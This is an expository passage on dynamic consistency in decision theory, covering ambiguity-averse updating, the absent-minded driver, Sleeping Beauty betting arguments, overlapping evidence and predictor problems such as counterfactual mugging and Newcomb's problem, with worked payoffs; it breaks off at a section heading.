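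Economists often describe this kind of planning as a game between a person's successive selves, which makes it unclear whose choices are being judged. Siniscalchi avoids this by starting from a single ranking of whole decision trees, which the agent makes at the outset. Suppose yellow pays the prize. The agent prefers a tree that offers only a bet on black to one that offers only a bet on red, yet it is indifferent between the red-only tree and a tree that offers both bets. It would like to commit to black but doesn't value having black as an option, which shows that it expects to choose red. An observer can therefore detect the agent's foresight from its initial choices, without asking what it believes about its future self.

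### Are the reversals an objection to the preferences?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that problems like these count against the Ellsberg preferences. They say that if the preferences are rational, so is behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or taking account of irrelevant sunk costs.

The charge about information concerns an agent that can bet immediately or first learn whether the ball is yellow. Yellow pays the prize in both cases. If the agent bets immediately, it chooses black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of the prize. If it waits, it will choose red, which now guarantees only 1/3. A sophisticated agent therefore refuses to hear the announcement, even when it is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to Hanany and Klibanoff's remedy, because they see no independent reason for a rational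 agent to distort its beliefs to suit its earlier choices.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that a theory of ambiguity can have any two of three features: dynamic consistency, separability and the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity. Each theory gives up one by design. In Hanany and Klibanoff's theory, for example, an agent's plan is meant to affect its later preferences, so calling this a distortion only restates a dislike of the theory.

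Siniscalchi points out that betting immediately also commits the agent to black. If the agent could hear the announcement and still be bound to bet on black, it would value this exactly as much as betting immediately, so the information itself does no harm. The agent turns the information down because it comes with an opportunity to switch to red, and the agent values avoiding that opportunity more than having the information.

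Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose that preferences are rational if the agent, on reflection, is not embarrassed by them and does not want to revise them. Siniscalchi accepts this test and adds that theorists should apply it before they analyse anything else. If an agent's preferences are still dynamically inconsistent after it has thought about them, the inconsistency alone is not grounds for objecting to how the agent copes with it.

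This reply succeeds against the claim that everyone must find the Ellsberg choices embarrassing once they see the consequences. But Siniscalchi himself requires rational preferences, whatever the agent concludes on reflection, to be transitive and never to lead to strictly dominated choices. On this ground he agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that naive choice is irrational. They could ask why he does not also require dynamic consistency. The explanation in terms of commitment also requires accepting that the agent needs protection from its own later choice, as the sophisticated agent did at Raiffa's urn.

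### Which contingencies did the agent plan for?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken. The principle concerns plans, so it should apply to the contingencies the agent envisages, not to those a theorist has drawn in a decision tree.

Hill's example, an investor in a drug company, has the same structure as the urn. Suppose the agent prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" before it is told what it will learn. Treating this preference as a plan for what to do after "not yellow" assumes that the agent expects to learn exactly whether the ball is yellow. But the agent may think that it could also learn nothing, and then its initial preference has to cover two situations in which it still has a choice. It may favour red after "not yellow" and black if it learns nothing, and its initial preference agrees with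 the latter. Hill proves that some agents with non-expected-utility preferences satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability when dynamic consistency is stated for the agent's own tree.

If the agent expects exactly the announcement in the theorist's tree, Hill's version of the principle requires its set of priors to be rectangular, which rules out the Ellsberg preferences. So an agent with those preferences must be using another tree, and its switch to red does not show that it is inconsistent. Economists normally assume that the agent understands the problem as they do, so this also gives them a reason to use rectangular sets in their models.

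Hill's argument is most convincing when the information comes as a surprise. Subjects in the Rotterdam experiment did not know about the second choice, so on Hill's view their first bets were not plans for it. The argument is less convincing when the agent has been told the whole tree. An agent can understand that it will learn whether the ball is yellow, know that 30 balls are red and still have the Ellsberg preferences. Hill's account then implies that the agent does not really envisage the tree, which is hard to believe if the agent can describe it correctly.

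Hill also revises the charge that the agent refuses free information. In his analysis, an agent refuses information only if accepting it would compromise other information it had expected to receive, so the refused information was not really free.

### Rebuilding the set from new data

So far, the agent has kept or discarded the priors it started with. In practice, an organisation such as a retailer may instead update its best estimate as data arrive and then draw a new range around it. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) shows that this can cause further reversals even when the organisation updates its estimate correctly.

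In Yan's example, an unknown state is either high or low. The agent's best estimate of the probability of "high" is 0.5, and its priors range from 0.3 to 0.7. It then sees a signal that has an 80% chance of appearing if the state is high and a 20% chance if it is low, so its best estimate rises to 0.8. The agent must choose between a sure payoff of 0.3 and a gamble that pays 1 if the state is high and loses 1 if it is low.

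| How the agent revises its set | New range for "high" | Worst case of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates every prior | 0.632 to 0.903 | 0.263 | Sure 0.3 |
| Draws a new range | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 | Gamble |

If nothing is at stake after the other signal, the plan to take the sure amount is worth 0.114 at the start and the plan to gamble is worth 0.1. The agent that updates every prior therefore keeps to its plan to take the sure amount, while the agent that draws a new range abandons it.

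Yan's condition for avoiding this is easiest to see in odds. At the start, the best estimate gives even odds of "high", and the odds across the set range from 3/7 to 7/3 of the best estimate's. The signal multiplies the odds under every prior by four, which leaves these ratios unchanged. A new range meets the condition only if it also preserves them. The range from 0.7 to 0.9 does not, because its odds run from 7/12 to 9/4 of the new best estimate's.

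Yan proves a general version for rules that change the set continuously, in settings where evidence can be arbitrarily weak. Drawing a new set always gives the same result as updating every prior if and only if the set keeps the same shape around the best estimate from one date to the next. Shape here is measured on a logarithmic scale of relative probabilities, and it may depend on the best estimate only through features that no possible evidence can change.

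This creates a difficulty for agents that want to learn. Suppose evidence could move an agent's best estimate in any direction, and its whole set of probabilities narrows to a single distribution as the estimate settles somewhere short of certainty. If the agent also satisfies Yan's condition, its set must have contained only one prior from the beginning. An agent that starts with several priors and narrows them in this way must therefore adopt a set different from the one it would have inherited, although the difference may be too small to change any particular choice.

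Yan's condition removes only the reversals that come from drawing a new set. An agent that meets it still updates every prior, and that alone made the agent at the Ellsberg urn switch to red. Yan notes that a fixed unknown quantity, such as the composition of an urn, links the probabilities in different branches, so the resulting set is generally not rectangular. The agent's set must also be rectangular for the evidence it expects if its stepwise choices are to match its best plan whatever bets it is offered.

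## Updating when memory or evidence is imperfect

An agent with a single prior can also abandon its best plan if it may forget where it is in the decision tree or if its possible pieces of evidence overlap. In either case it maximises expected utility and appears to update in the standard way, but the plan's expected utility is no longer the probability-weighted average of the expected utilities the agent calculates after updating.

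### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

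Because he cannot tell the exits apart, any plan applies to both. If he must either always exit or always continue, continuing is better, and it gets him to the motel. But when he reaches an exit, knowing that he always continues, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, so he wants to exit. If he then reasons that he would also have exited earlier, he concludes that he must be at the first exit and should continue.

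He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

value of p = 4p(1 − p) + p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

If he made this trip many times, he would reach the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. So when he sees an exit, he gives probability 0.6 to its being the first. Suppose he now reconsiders p, for this exit and for any exit still to come. The value is

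0.6 × [4p(1 − p) + p²] + 0.4 × [4(1 − p) + p]

This is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He therefore wants to change the plan, although his tastes have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. If he makes this change at every exit, his trips will be worth only 1 on average.

The driver's belief about which exit he has reached also depends on his plan. If he plans to continue with probability 1/3, he should assign probability 0.75 to being at the first exit, and the best probability of continuing is then 1/2. The only plan he would not want to change on reaching an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar.

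### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their view, the driver knows that the same reasoning will guide him at the other exit, but he can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at p = 2/3 and ask whether to exit or continue now.

| Where he is | Probability | Exit now | Continue now |
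|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Second exit | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is true only when p = 2/3. If he expected to continue more often than that, exiting now would be better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would be better. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that an agent never has a reason to depart from a best plan if it can randomise and forms its beliefs by counting visits, as the driver did.

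But the driver has no positive reason to follow the plan either. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, points out that if every choice is worth 1.6, the driver cannot infer from his own rationality that he will continue with probability 2/3, so he has to expect it already. If he has nothing to randomise with, no choice passes the test, because he should exit if he expects always to continue and continue if he expects always to exit.

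Some bad plans also pass this test, as Wei Dai notes in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The driver should plan to always continue. But if he expects to always exit, he is sure he is at the first exit and continuing would take him to the second, where he would exit and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out, as an updateless agent would.

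In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply to their critics by questioning why a driver who changes his mind should assume that the change affects only his current choice, and not what he will do when identical circumstances arise again. They find both assumptions plausible and regard neither as the only correct one. They also object to Itzhak Gilboa's approach. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argued that decision theorists should reformulate such problems so that the agent never meets the same situation twice on one path. He treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. In that game, one agent can exit while the other continues, for an average payoff of 2, but no plan available to the driver achieves this.

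Aumann and his colleagues show that the driver need not abandon his plan, but their argument is much less help in finding it, because at the exit he has to take as given the probability he is trying to choose.

### Orders to a forgetful self

Ordinary forgetting can cause a similar conflict. Suppose an agent sees a coin land heads or tails. It can stop and receive 2, or go on and later have to choose left or right, having forgotten how the coin landed. Left pays 3 after heads and 0 after tails, while right pays 0 after heads and 4 after tails.

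The best plan, worth 3 on average, is to stop after heads, and to go on and choose right after tails. But once the agent has seen heads, it would abandon this plan if it could then change both choices, because going on and choosing left gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

Pierpaolo Battigalli argued that the agent cannot switch to left, because its later self won't know that the earlier self has departed from the plan and so will choose right. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that an agent may remember an instruction without remembering the reason for it, just as an officer in the field might be able to send the artillery an order to fire without being able to describe the enemy's position. But if the agent can remember "left", it has more plans available than the tree shows. It could have planned from the start to choose left after heads and right after tails, which is worth 3.5, and then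 it would have no reason to change its mind.

### Counting exits or counting journeys

The driver's belief of 0.6 comes from counting exits. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule under which he keeps the original probability of each complete journey and divides it equally among the exits on that journey. With p = 2/3, he leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3, all of which is assigned to that exit. Journeys that reach both exits have the remaining probability of 2/3, so each exit receives 1/3 from them. His probability of being at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

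Philosophers call people who count occasions "thirders" and people who divide up histories "halfers", after their answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem described below. The driver's choice also depends on how he evaluates his options. Under causal decision theory, he considers what his act would bring about, so he holds his choice at the other exit fixed. Under evidential decision theory, he considers what his act would indicate, including that he makes the same choice at the other exit.

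| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Has no reason to leave the plan of 2/3 | Prefers continuing (5/3) to exiting (4/3) |
| Evidential | Prefers to continue with probability 0.53 | Keeps to the plan of 2/3 |

The evidential thirder chooses p to maximise (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the average payoff per exit reached. Under the original plan, this average is 1.6, while the average payoff per journey is 4/3. The average per exit is higher because it counts the better journeys twice, since they include two exits, and the disastrous ones only once. Setting p at 0.53 raises the average per exit to 1.67 but lowers the average per journey to about 1.28. The driver gets one payoff per journey, so he should maximise the average per journey instead.

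The evidential halfer avoids this error. Each journey keeps the probability it had in the bar, so at an exit the driver still values p at 4p(1 − p) + p². Schwarz concludes that the paradox depends on the thirder's way of assigning beliefs. But suppose somebody tells the driver that he is at the first exit, just before he uses a device that makes him continue with probability 2/3. By the halfer's rule, he should now give continuing a probability of only 1/2. It is hard to see why learning where he is should make him doubt a device whose chances he knows and which he has not yet used.

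Even the causal thirder and the evidential halfer don't agree completely. The causal thirder is indifferent between his options and values them at 1.6, while the evidential halfer strictly prefers the original plan and values it at 4/3. A later paper in *Synthese*, *Lost memories and useless coins*, finds that the four combinations of causal or evidential decision theory with thirder or halfer credences all lead to different solutions.

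Counting exits is the right method when the payoffs arise at each exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry give an example in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger travels along a road with two exits, and at each one there is an even chance that the trip ends. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the trip passes both. The passenger should refuse a ticket at the start, because the chance of winning is only one in four. But if someone offers a ticket at each exit, and the passenger cannot tell the exits apart, the passenger should buy. Half of the trips then cost $30, a quarter cost $60, and a quarter cost $60 and win $200, an average gain of $5. This agrees with the thirder's probability of 1/3 that the trip will pass both exits. Buying involves no change of plan, since even at the start the passenger would want to buy at every exit.

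Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend 0.53 as the right probability for the driver. They reject the common assumption that he learns nothing on reaching an exit. In their model, he is uncertain about both his destination and the time, and reaching an exit rules out that it is the later time and he has already turned off. They also show that with any other choice, he could be offered a series of bets that guarantees him a loss. But choosing 0.53 lowers the average value of his journeys, so the threat of a guaranteed loss seems a better reason for him to be careful about betting than to drive differently.

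### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she already knew she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

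Christopher Hitchcock devised a betting argument against halfers. In a version with simple numbers, a bookmaker offers Beauty an even $15 bet on tails on Sunday, and an even $10 bet on heads each time she wakes. A halfer who considers each bet separately thinks they are all fair.

| Beauty's gain or loss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Bets on heads when she wakes | +$10 | −$20 |
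| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't, because he makes the same offer at every awakening. A thirder refuses the $10 bet, since she thinks heads is less likely than tails.

A halfer who follows evidential decision theory also refuses it. If she accepts now, she will accept at any other awakening, so in total she would gain $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails. An evidential thirder makes the opposite mistake, because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her probability and again in the payoff. She would accept an offer that costs her $40 on heads and pays her $10 per awakening on tails, since 1/3 × $40 equals 2/3 × $20. If she also bet $30 on heads at even odds on Sunday, she loses $10 however the coin lands.

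In 2010, Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Either combination also lets the absentminded driver keep to his plan. On this view, the bets don't determine what Beauty should believe until she has chosen between causal and evidential decision theory.

However, this pairing doesn't protect evidential halfers from every bookmaker. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that if Beauty learns it is Monday, the usual halfer rule raises her probability of heads to 2/3. A bookmaker who has sold her the same $15 bet on Sunday can then offer her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. She considers it fair, but the two bets together lose her $5 however the coin lands. Evidential reasoning doesn't help her, because the bookmaker makes this offer only once. The same feature of halfing made the driver doubt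 his device. Some halfers respond by keeping the probability at 1/2 after Beauty learns it is Monday, but then she is no longer conditionalizing in the usual way.

Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential decision theorists accept a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. The post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* reports that Joseph Halpern constructed a set of bets against thirders in 2006. It argues that vulnerability to such bets does not make a halfer irrational.

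Other arguments about what Beauty should believe don't rely on bets. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the thirder's answer follows from standard conditionalization once the problem is represented correctly. Ackermans (2024) reaches the same answer in *Sleeping Beauty* by imagining that Beauty has a lucid dream each day.

### Evidence that overlaps

Piccione and Rubinstein mention a different driver, who recognises the first exit but at the second does not know which one he has reached. His possible pieces of evidence are "first" and "first or second", which overlap. He could work out that he is at the second exit because he doesn't recognise it as the first, but he may not think of this. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board studies variants in which the driver's evidence does not partition his decision nodes. In one, the best plan fails the test that Aumann and his colleagues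 proposed. Board also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

Overlapping evidence causes problems even when the agent remembers everything. Suppose there are three equally likely states. One lamp lights up in states 1 and 2, and another lights up in states 2 and 3. When the agent sees a lit lamp, it rules out the state in which that lamp would be dark, but it infers nothing from a dark lamp. It therefore learns {1, 2} in state 1, {2} in state 2 and {2, 3} in state 3. Someone then offers it a bet that wins 2 in state 2 and loses 1.5 otherwise.

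| State | What the agent learns | Its probability of state 2 | Expected value of the bet | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| 2 | {2} | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | {2, 3} | 1/2 | 0.25 | −1.5 |

The agent accepts the bet in every state and loses 1/3 on average. Before seeing the lamps, it valued the bet at −1/3 and planned to refuse it. If it foresaw its own reasoning, it would pay up to 1/3 to avoid seeing the lamps, so Good's theorem about free information fails here. The sum in Good's proof would put the value of seeing the lamps at 2/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 1, which is too high because it counts state 2 three times, once for each piece of evidence that includes it.

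In 1989 the economist John Geanakoplos identified conditions under which information still helps an agent whose evidence does not partition the states. The agent must never learn anything false, and whenever it knows something, it must know that it knows it. Any two pieces of evidence must also either share no states or be nested, with one containing the other. The lamps violate only this last condition. If the second lamp were broken, the agent would learn {1, 2} in states 1 and 2, and nothing in state 3. Ignoring the dark lamp would then do it no harm, because it would accept the bet in states 1 and 2, refuse it in state 3, and gain 1/6 on average.

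### The proposition learned and the fact of learning it

The agent with two working lamps could avoid the loss by conditioning on the fact that it learned a proposition, rather than on the proposition itself. When only the first lamp is lit, it learns that the state is 1 or 2. It learns exactly this only in state 1, so if it conditioned on having learned it, it would know the state and refuse the bet. It would then accept only when both lamps were lit, which is worth 2/3 on average.

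The Monty Hall problem is a familiar example of the same difference. A car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car. Suppose he opens door 3. If the contestant conditions on the proposition that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely. But if the host chooses at random between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1, conditioning on the fact that he opened door 3 gives door 2 a probability of 2/3. The contestant should use the second answer and switch.

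The arguments for Bayes' rule support conditioning on the fact that the agent learned a proposition, rather than on the proposition itself. The agent receives exactly one body of evidence in each state, so the facts about what it received partition the states even when the propositions it learned do not. Brown's comparison of update rules then applies to those facts. The two ways of conditioning agree when the agent learns a proposition in every state where it is true, which is why the standard derivations do not need to distinguish between them.

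The philosopher Matthias Hild concluded in 1998 that coherence arguments, which people usually cite in support of ordinary conditionalization, count against it whenever the two rules differ. In 2017 Miriam Schoenfield argued similarly that the update rule with the highest expected accuracy is to condition on having learned the proposition, rather than on the proposition itself. In the lamp example, the agent that conditions on the proposition has an average squared error of 1/3, summed over its probabilities for the three states. The agent that conditions on having learned it has no error.

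This advice is easy to follow if the agent can see both lamps and has failed to think about the dark one. But some philosophers, known as externalists, hold that a rational agent can be uncertain about what its evidence is. Suppose the agent in state 1 cannot tell whether it has learned {1, 2} or {2}. Then an instruction to become certain of state 1 whenever its evidence is {1, 2} helps little, because the agent doesn't know when the instruction applies.

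J. Dmitri Gallow proposed in 2021 that externalists should give up conditionalization and evaluate an agent's dispositions to learn, allowing for the chance that they will misfire. For example, suppose the agent in state 2 notices both lamps half the time, only the first a quarter of the time and only the second a quarter of the time. In states 1 and 3 it always notices the lit lamp. When it notices only the first lamp, the probability of state 2 is then (1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 1/5. Conditioning on the proposition alone would give 1/2, and the probability would be 0 if the agent never made mistakes. At 1/5 the bet is worth −0.8, so the agent refuses it.

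Pablo Zendejas Medina has since defended ordinary conditionalization for externalists. He argues that the accuracy argument and Lewis's betting argument both rest on a mistaken view of what it means to carry out an earlier plan when one may be uncertain about one's evidence, and he offers new planning arguments that avoid this mistake. His defence preserves the idea that people should believe what their evidence supports, but it does not change the bet's payoffs. An agent that conditions on each proposition and acts on the result will still accept the bet in all three states and lose 1/3 on average.

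## When others predict the agent's policy

An agent with a perfect memory, clear evidence and a single prior can still abandon its best plan if someone has predicted what it will do. The predictor can reward the agent in one branch for what it would have done in another, and the arguments for Bayes' rule depend on the assumption that this cannot happen.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a truthful and reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent first hears about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

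| Policy on tails | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is clearly better, but after tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Nesov also rules out the usual ways around the problem. The agent did not know about the arrangement beforehand, so it could not have signed a contract to pay, and it will never meet the predictor again.

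The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it predicts correctly with probability q, a policy of paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and one of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

Causal and evidential decision theory both tell the agent to refuse. Under either theory, the agent updates on what it has seen and then weights each outcome by a probability, but the probabilities differ:

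evidential value of a = Σ P(outcome | evidence, a) × u(outcome)

causal value of a = Σ P(outcome | evidence, do a) × u(outcome)

Here "do a" means imposing the act from outside, which leaves earlier events unchanged. The evidential agent therefore treats its act as evidence about the prediction, and the causal agent does not. This difference doesn't matter after tails. Paying may be strong evidence that the predictor expected payment, but that prediction earns the agent money only on heads, which now has probability zero, so both agents compare −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing.

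An evidential agent would commit to paying at any point before it learns how the coin landed, but a causal agent would do so only while its commitment could still influence the prediction. Once the predictor has finished studying the causal agent, the agent regards the prediction as settled and prefers to refuse, even before the toss.

These verdicts assume that the agent is sure the request is real. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by simulating the agent receiving the request. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real person on tails or the simulated one on heads, and it cares about the real person's money, then paying is again worth $4,950, and even a causal agent would pay.

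### A version with playing cards

The conflict does not require a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars.

If Alice's card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 on those. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. So as long as Bob knows her policy, she prefers before the deal to hide every card. Once she holds a low card, however, she can save 25 cents by showing it, and a policy of hiding low cards would have helped her only if she had drawn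 a high one.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent box

Two older problems have a similar structure, but in them the agent that follows its plan benefits in the actual world. Both resemble Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in it only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. An evidential agent takes only box B, because doing so is evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is in them.

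Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 when it sees the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also states this condition. Suppose too that the agent takes the $1,000 if it finds box B empty.

| Policy when both boxes are full | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Expected value |
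|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that sees two full boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. The evidential agent now agrees with the causal one, because it can already see the million.

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the policy of paying costs the agent $10,990 on average and the policy of refusing costs $990,000. Once the agent is in the city, however, paying costs it $1,000 and gains it nothing, so an agent that follows either theory refuses. It knows in the desert that it will refuse, so it cannot honestly promise to pay.

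Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are the same. In each, somebody gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if they predict that it will later give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, since refusing means betraying somebody who saved your life. This matters for using the case as evidence, because someone who pays out of gratitude or integrity values the payment itself, and so can pay on arrival without following an earlier plan.

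The problems differ in when the agent turns against its plan and in who gains if it doesn't.

| Problem | When a causal agent reverses | When an evidential agent reverses | Who gains from following the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | After the prediction | Never | The actual agent |
| Newcomb, transparent box | After the prediction | On seeing the million | The actual agent |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | After the driver has judged it | On getting the ride | The actual agent |
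| Counterfactual mugging | After the prediction, or on seeing tails if that comes first | On seeing tails | Only the agent that would have seen heads |

If 100 agents have each policy, then with transparent boxes about 99 of those who would leave the $1,000 see a full box, compared with one of those who would take both. Nearly all the agents who leave the $1,000 are therefore millionaires because of their policy. In counterfactual mugging, about 50 of the 100 agents who would pay lose $100 and get nothing in return. The argument that the policy is profitable is therefore weaker there, at least when made to someone who has seen tails.

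The transparent box also makes free information harmful. An evidential agent wearing a blindfold would face the original Newcomb problem, take only box B and expect $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold if the predictor takes it into account. Good's theorem about free information does not apply here because it assumes that the probability of each piece of evidence is fixed, whereas the agent's chance of seeing a full box depends on what it would do after seeing one.

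### Why Hammond's theorem does not apply

These reversals do not contradict Hammond's derivation of expected utility, because the problems are not decision trees in his sense. Hammond takes the probabilities at chance nodes from outside the problem, and each path ends in a fixed consequence. In counterfactual mugging, the heads branch has no fixed consequence, because the agent receives $10,000 there if it would pay on tails and nothing otherwise.

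In his proof of independence, both plans led to the same lottery N on the branch without a choice. Here the two plans give

pay: ½(−$100) + ½($10,000)

refuse: ½($0) + ½($0)

The branch the agent doesn't reach also changes with the agent's choice. Independence does not determine how to rank two mixtures that differ in both parts. The agent also can't find the best plan by evaluating the tails branch alone, because most of the value of paying is on the other branch.

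One could force the problem into Hammond's framework by treating the prediction as an event with a fixed probability s. The policy of paying is then worth 5,000s − 50 and the policy of refusing is worth 5,000s. Refusing is better by $50 before the toss and by $100 after tails, so the agent never changes its mind. A causal agent sees the problem this way once the predictor has made its prediction. The conflict disappears only because the tree omits the dependence of s on the agent's policy.

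The theorem therefore cannot settle whether to pay. An expected-utility maximiser that always carries out the policy its prior ranks highest will pay. In every tree Hammond considers, it makes the same choices as an agent that updates and then picks the best action. Both agents satisfy his conditions, and they differ only in problems his trees exclude.

No agent that finds the bet attractive at the start could satisfy all his conditions if they were extended to problems with predictors. Consistency in continuation trees would require it to refuse the request after tails, as it would refuse a stranger who asked for $100 and offered nothing. Consequentialism would require it to pay, because it should end up with the lottery it would pick in a single move. At Raiffa's urn, an agent could meet both requirements by satisfying independence, but here it has to give one up.

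### Is it a mistake to refuse?

One diagnosis blames updating, or more exactly separability. The agent that sees tails disregards the heads branch, even though its policy has effects there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Scott Garrabrant, quoted in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, goes further and calls expected utility maximisation a mistake, because every argument for it that he knows assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities they have ruled out. Counterfactual mugging does not support so broad a conclusion, because an agent that pays has to give up only separability and can still satisfy independence by ranking policies by their expected utility.

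Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, supports this diagnosis by asking whether a decision rule recommends itself when an agent uses it to choose among rules. He does not count a failure against the rule if it arises because the agent expects to forget something, to disobey the rule or to change its values, as Ulysses will when he hears the sirens. But an evidential agent facing transparent boxes updates by Bayes' rule, keeps the same values and does what its theory recommends, and before it sees the boxes it still prefers a rule of taking one box whatever it sees. Meacham considers this a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for a different theory. Causal decision theory fails the same test in a problem with infinitely many choices.

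On the opposing view, the updated agent is right to refuse, and its earlier self had different interests. Before the toss, the agent could still end up on either branch, so it was willing to give up $100 on tails for $10,000 on heads. After tails, it has nothing to gain from the heads branch. Its refusal is like a losing gambler's wish to have the stake back, which nobody thinks irrational. The gambler has already put down the stake, but the agent still has its $100 and can refuse to pay.

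Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a related defence of taking both boxes. They said that if somebody predicts behaviour well and rewards irrationality, irrational people will do well, but that this doesn't make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory would endorse.

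The later self's extra knowledge does not justify refusing to pay, because the earlier self's plan already says what to do after tails. But the earlier self chose that plan for the sake of the payoff after heads, and commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether that payoff still matters once the coin has landed tails. One asked the agent to imagine hearing that it would have received $10,000 if it had been the kind of person who pays, in which case it would certainly wish it were. Another replied that this describes the situation after heads, and the coin has landed tails. They disagree about separability, which concerns whether a benefit on a branch that did not occur can be a reason to act, so neither can use their own answer as evidence against the other.

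The claim that payers do better overall also depends on which predictors exist. Another reader proposed a predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Nesov's. If the agent will meet that predictor with probability m and Nesov's otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − m) and refusing is worth 10,000m, so refusing is better once m exceeds about one third. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes the same point with a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Those people leave with $1,001,000, and people who would take one box leave with $1,000. A payer can fairly reply that Nesov's agent knows which predictor it has met. But the agent learned that from the meeting, so the payer has to explain why it may use that information and not the result of the toss.

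### Inconsistency without new information

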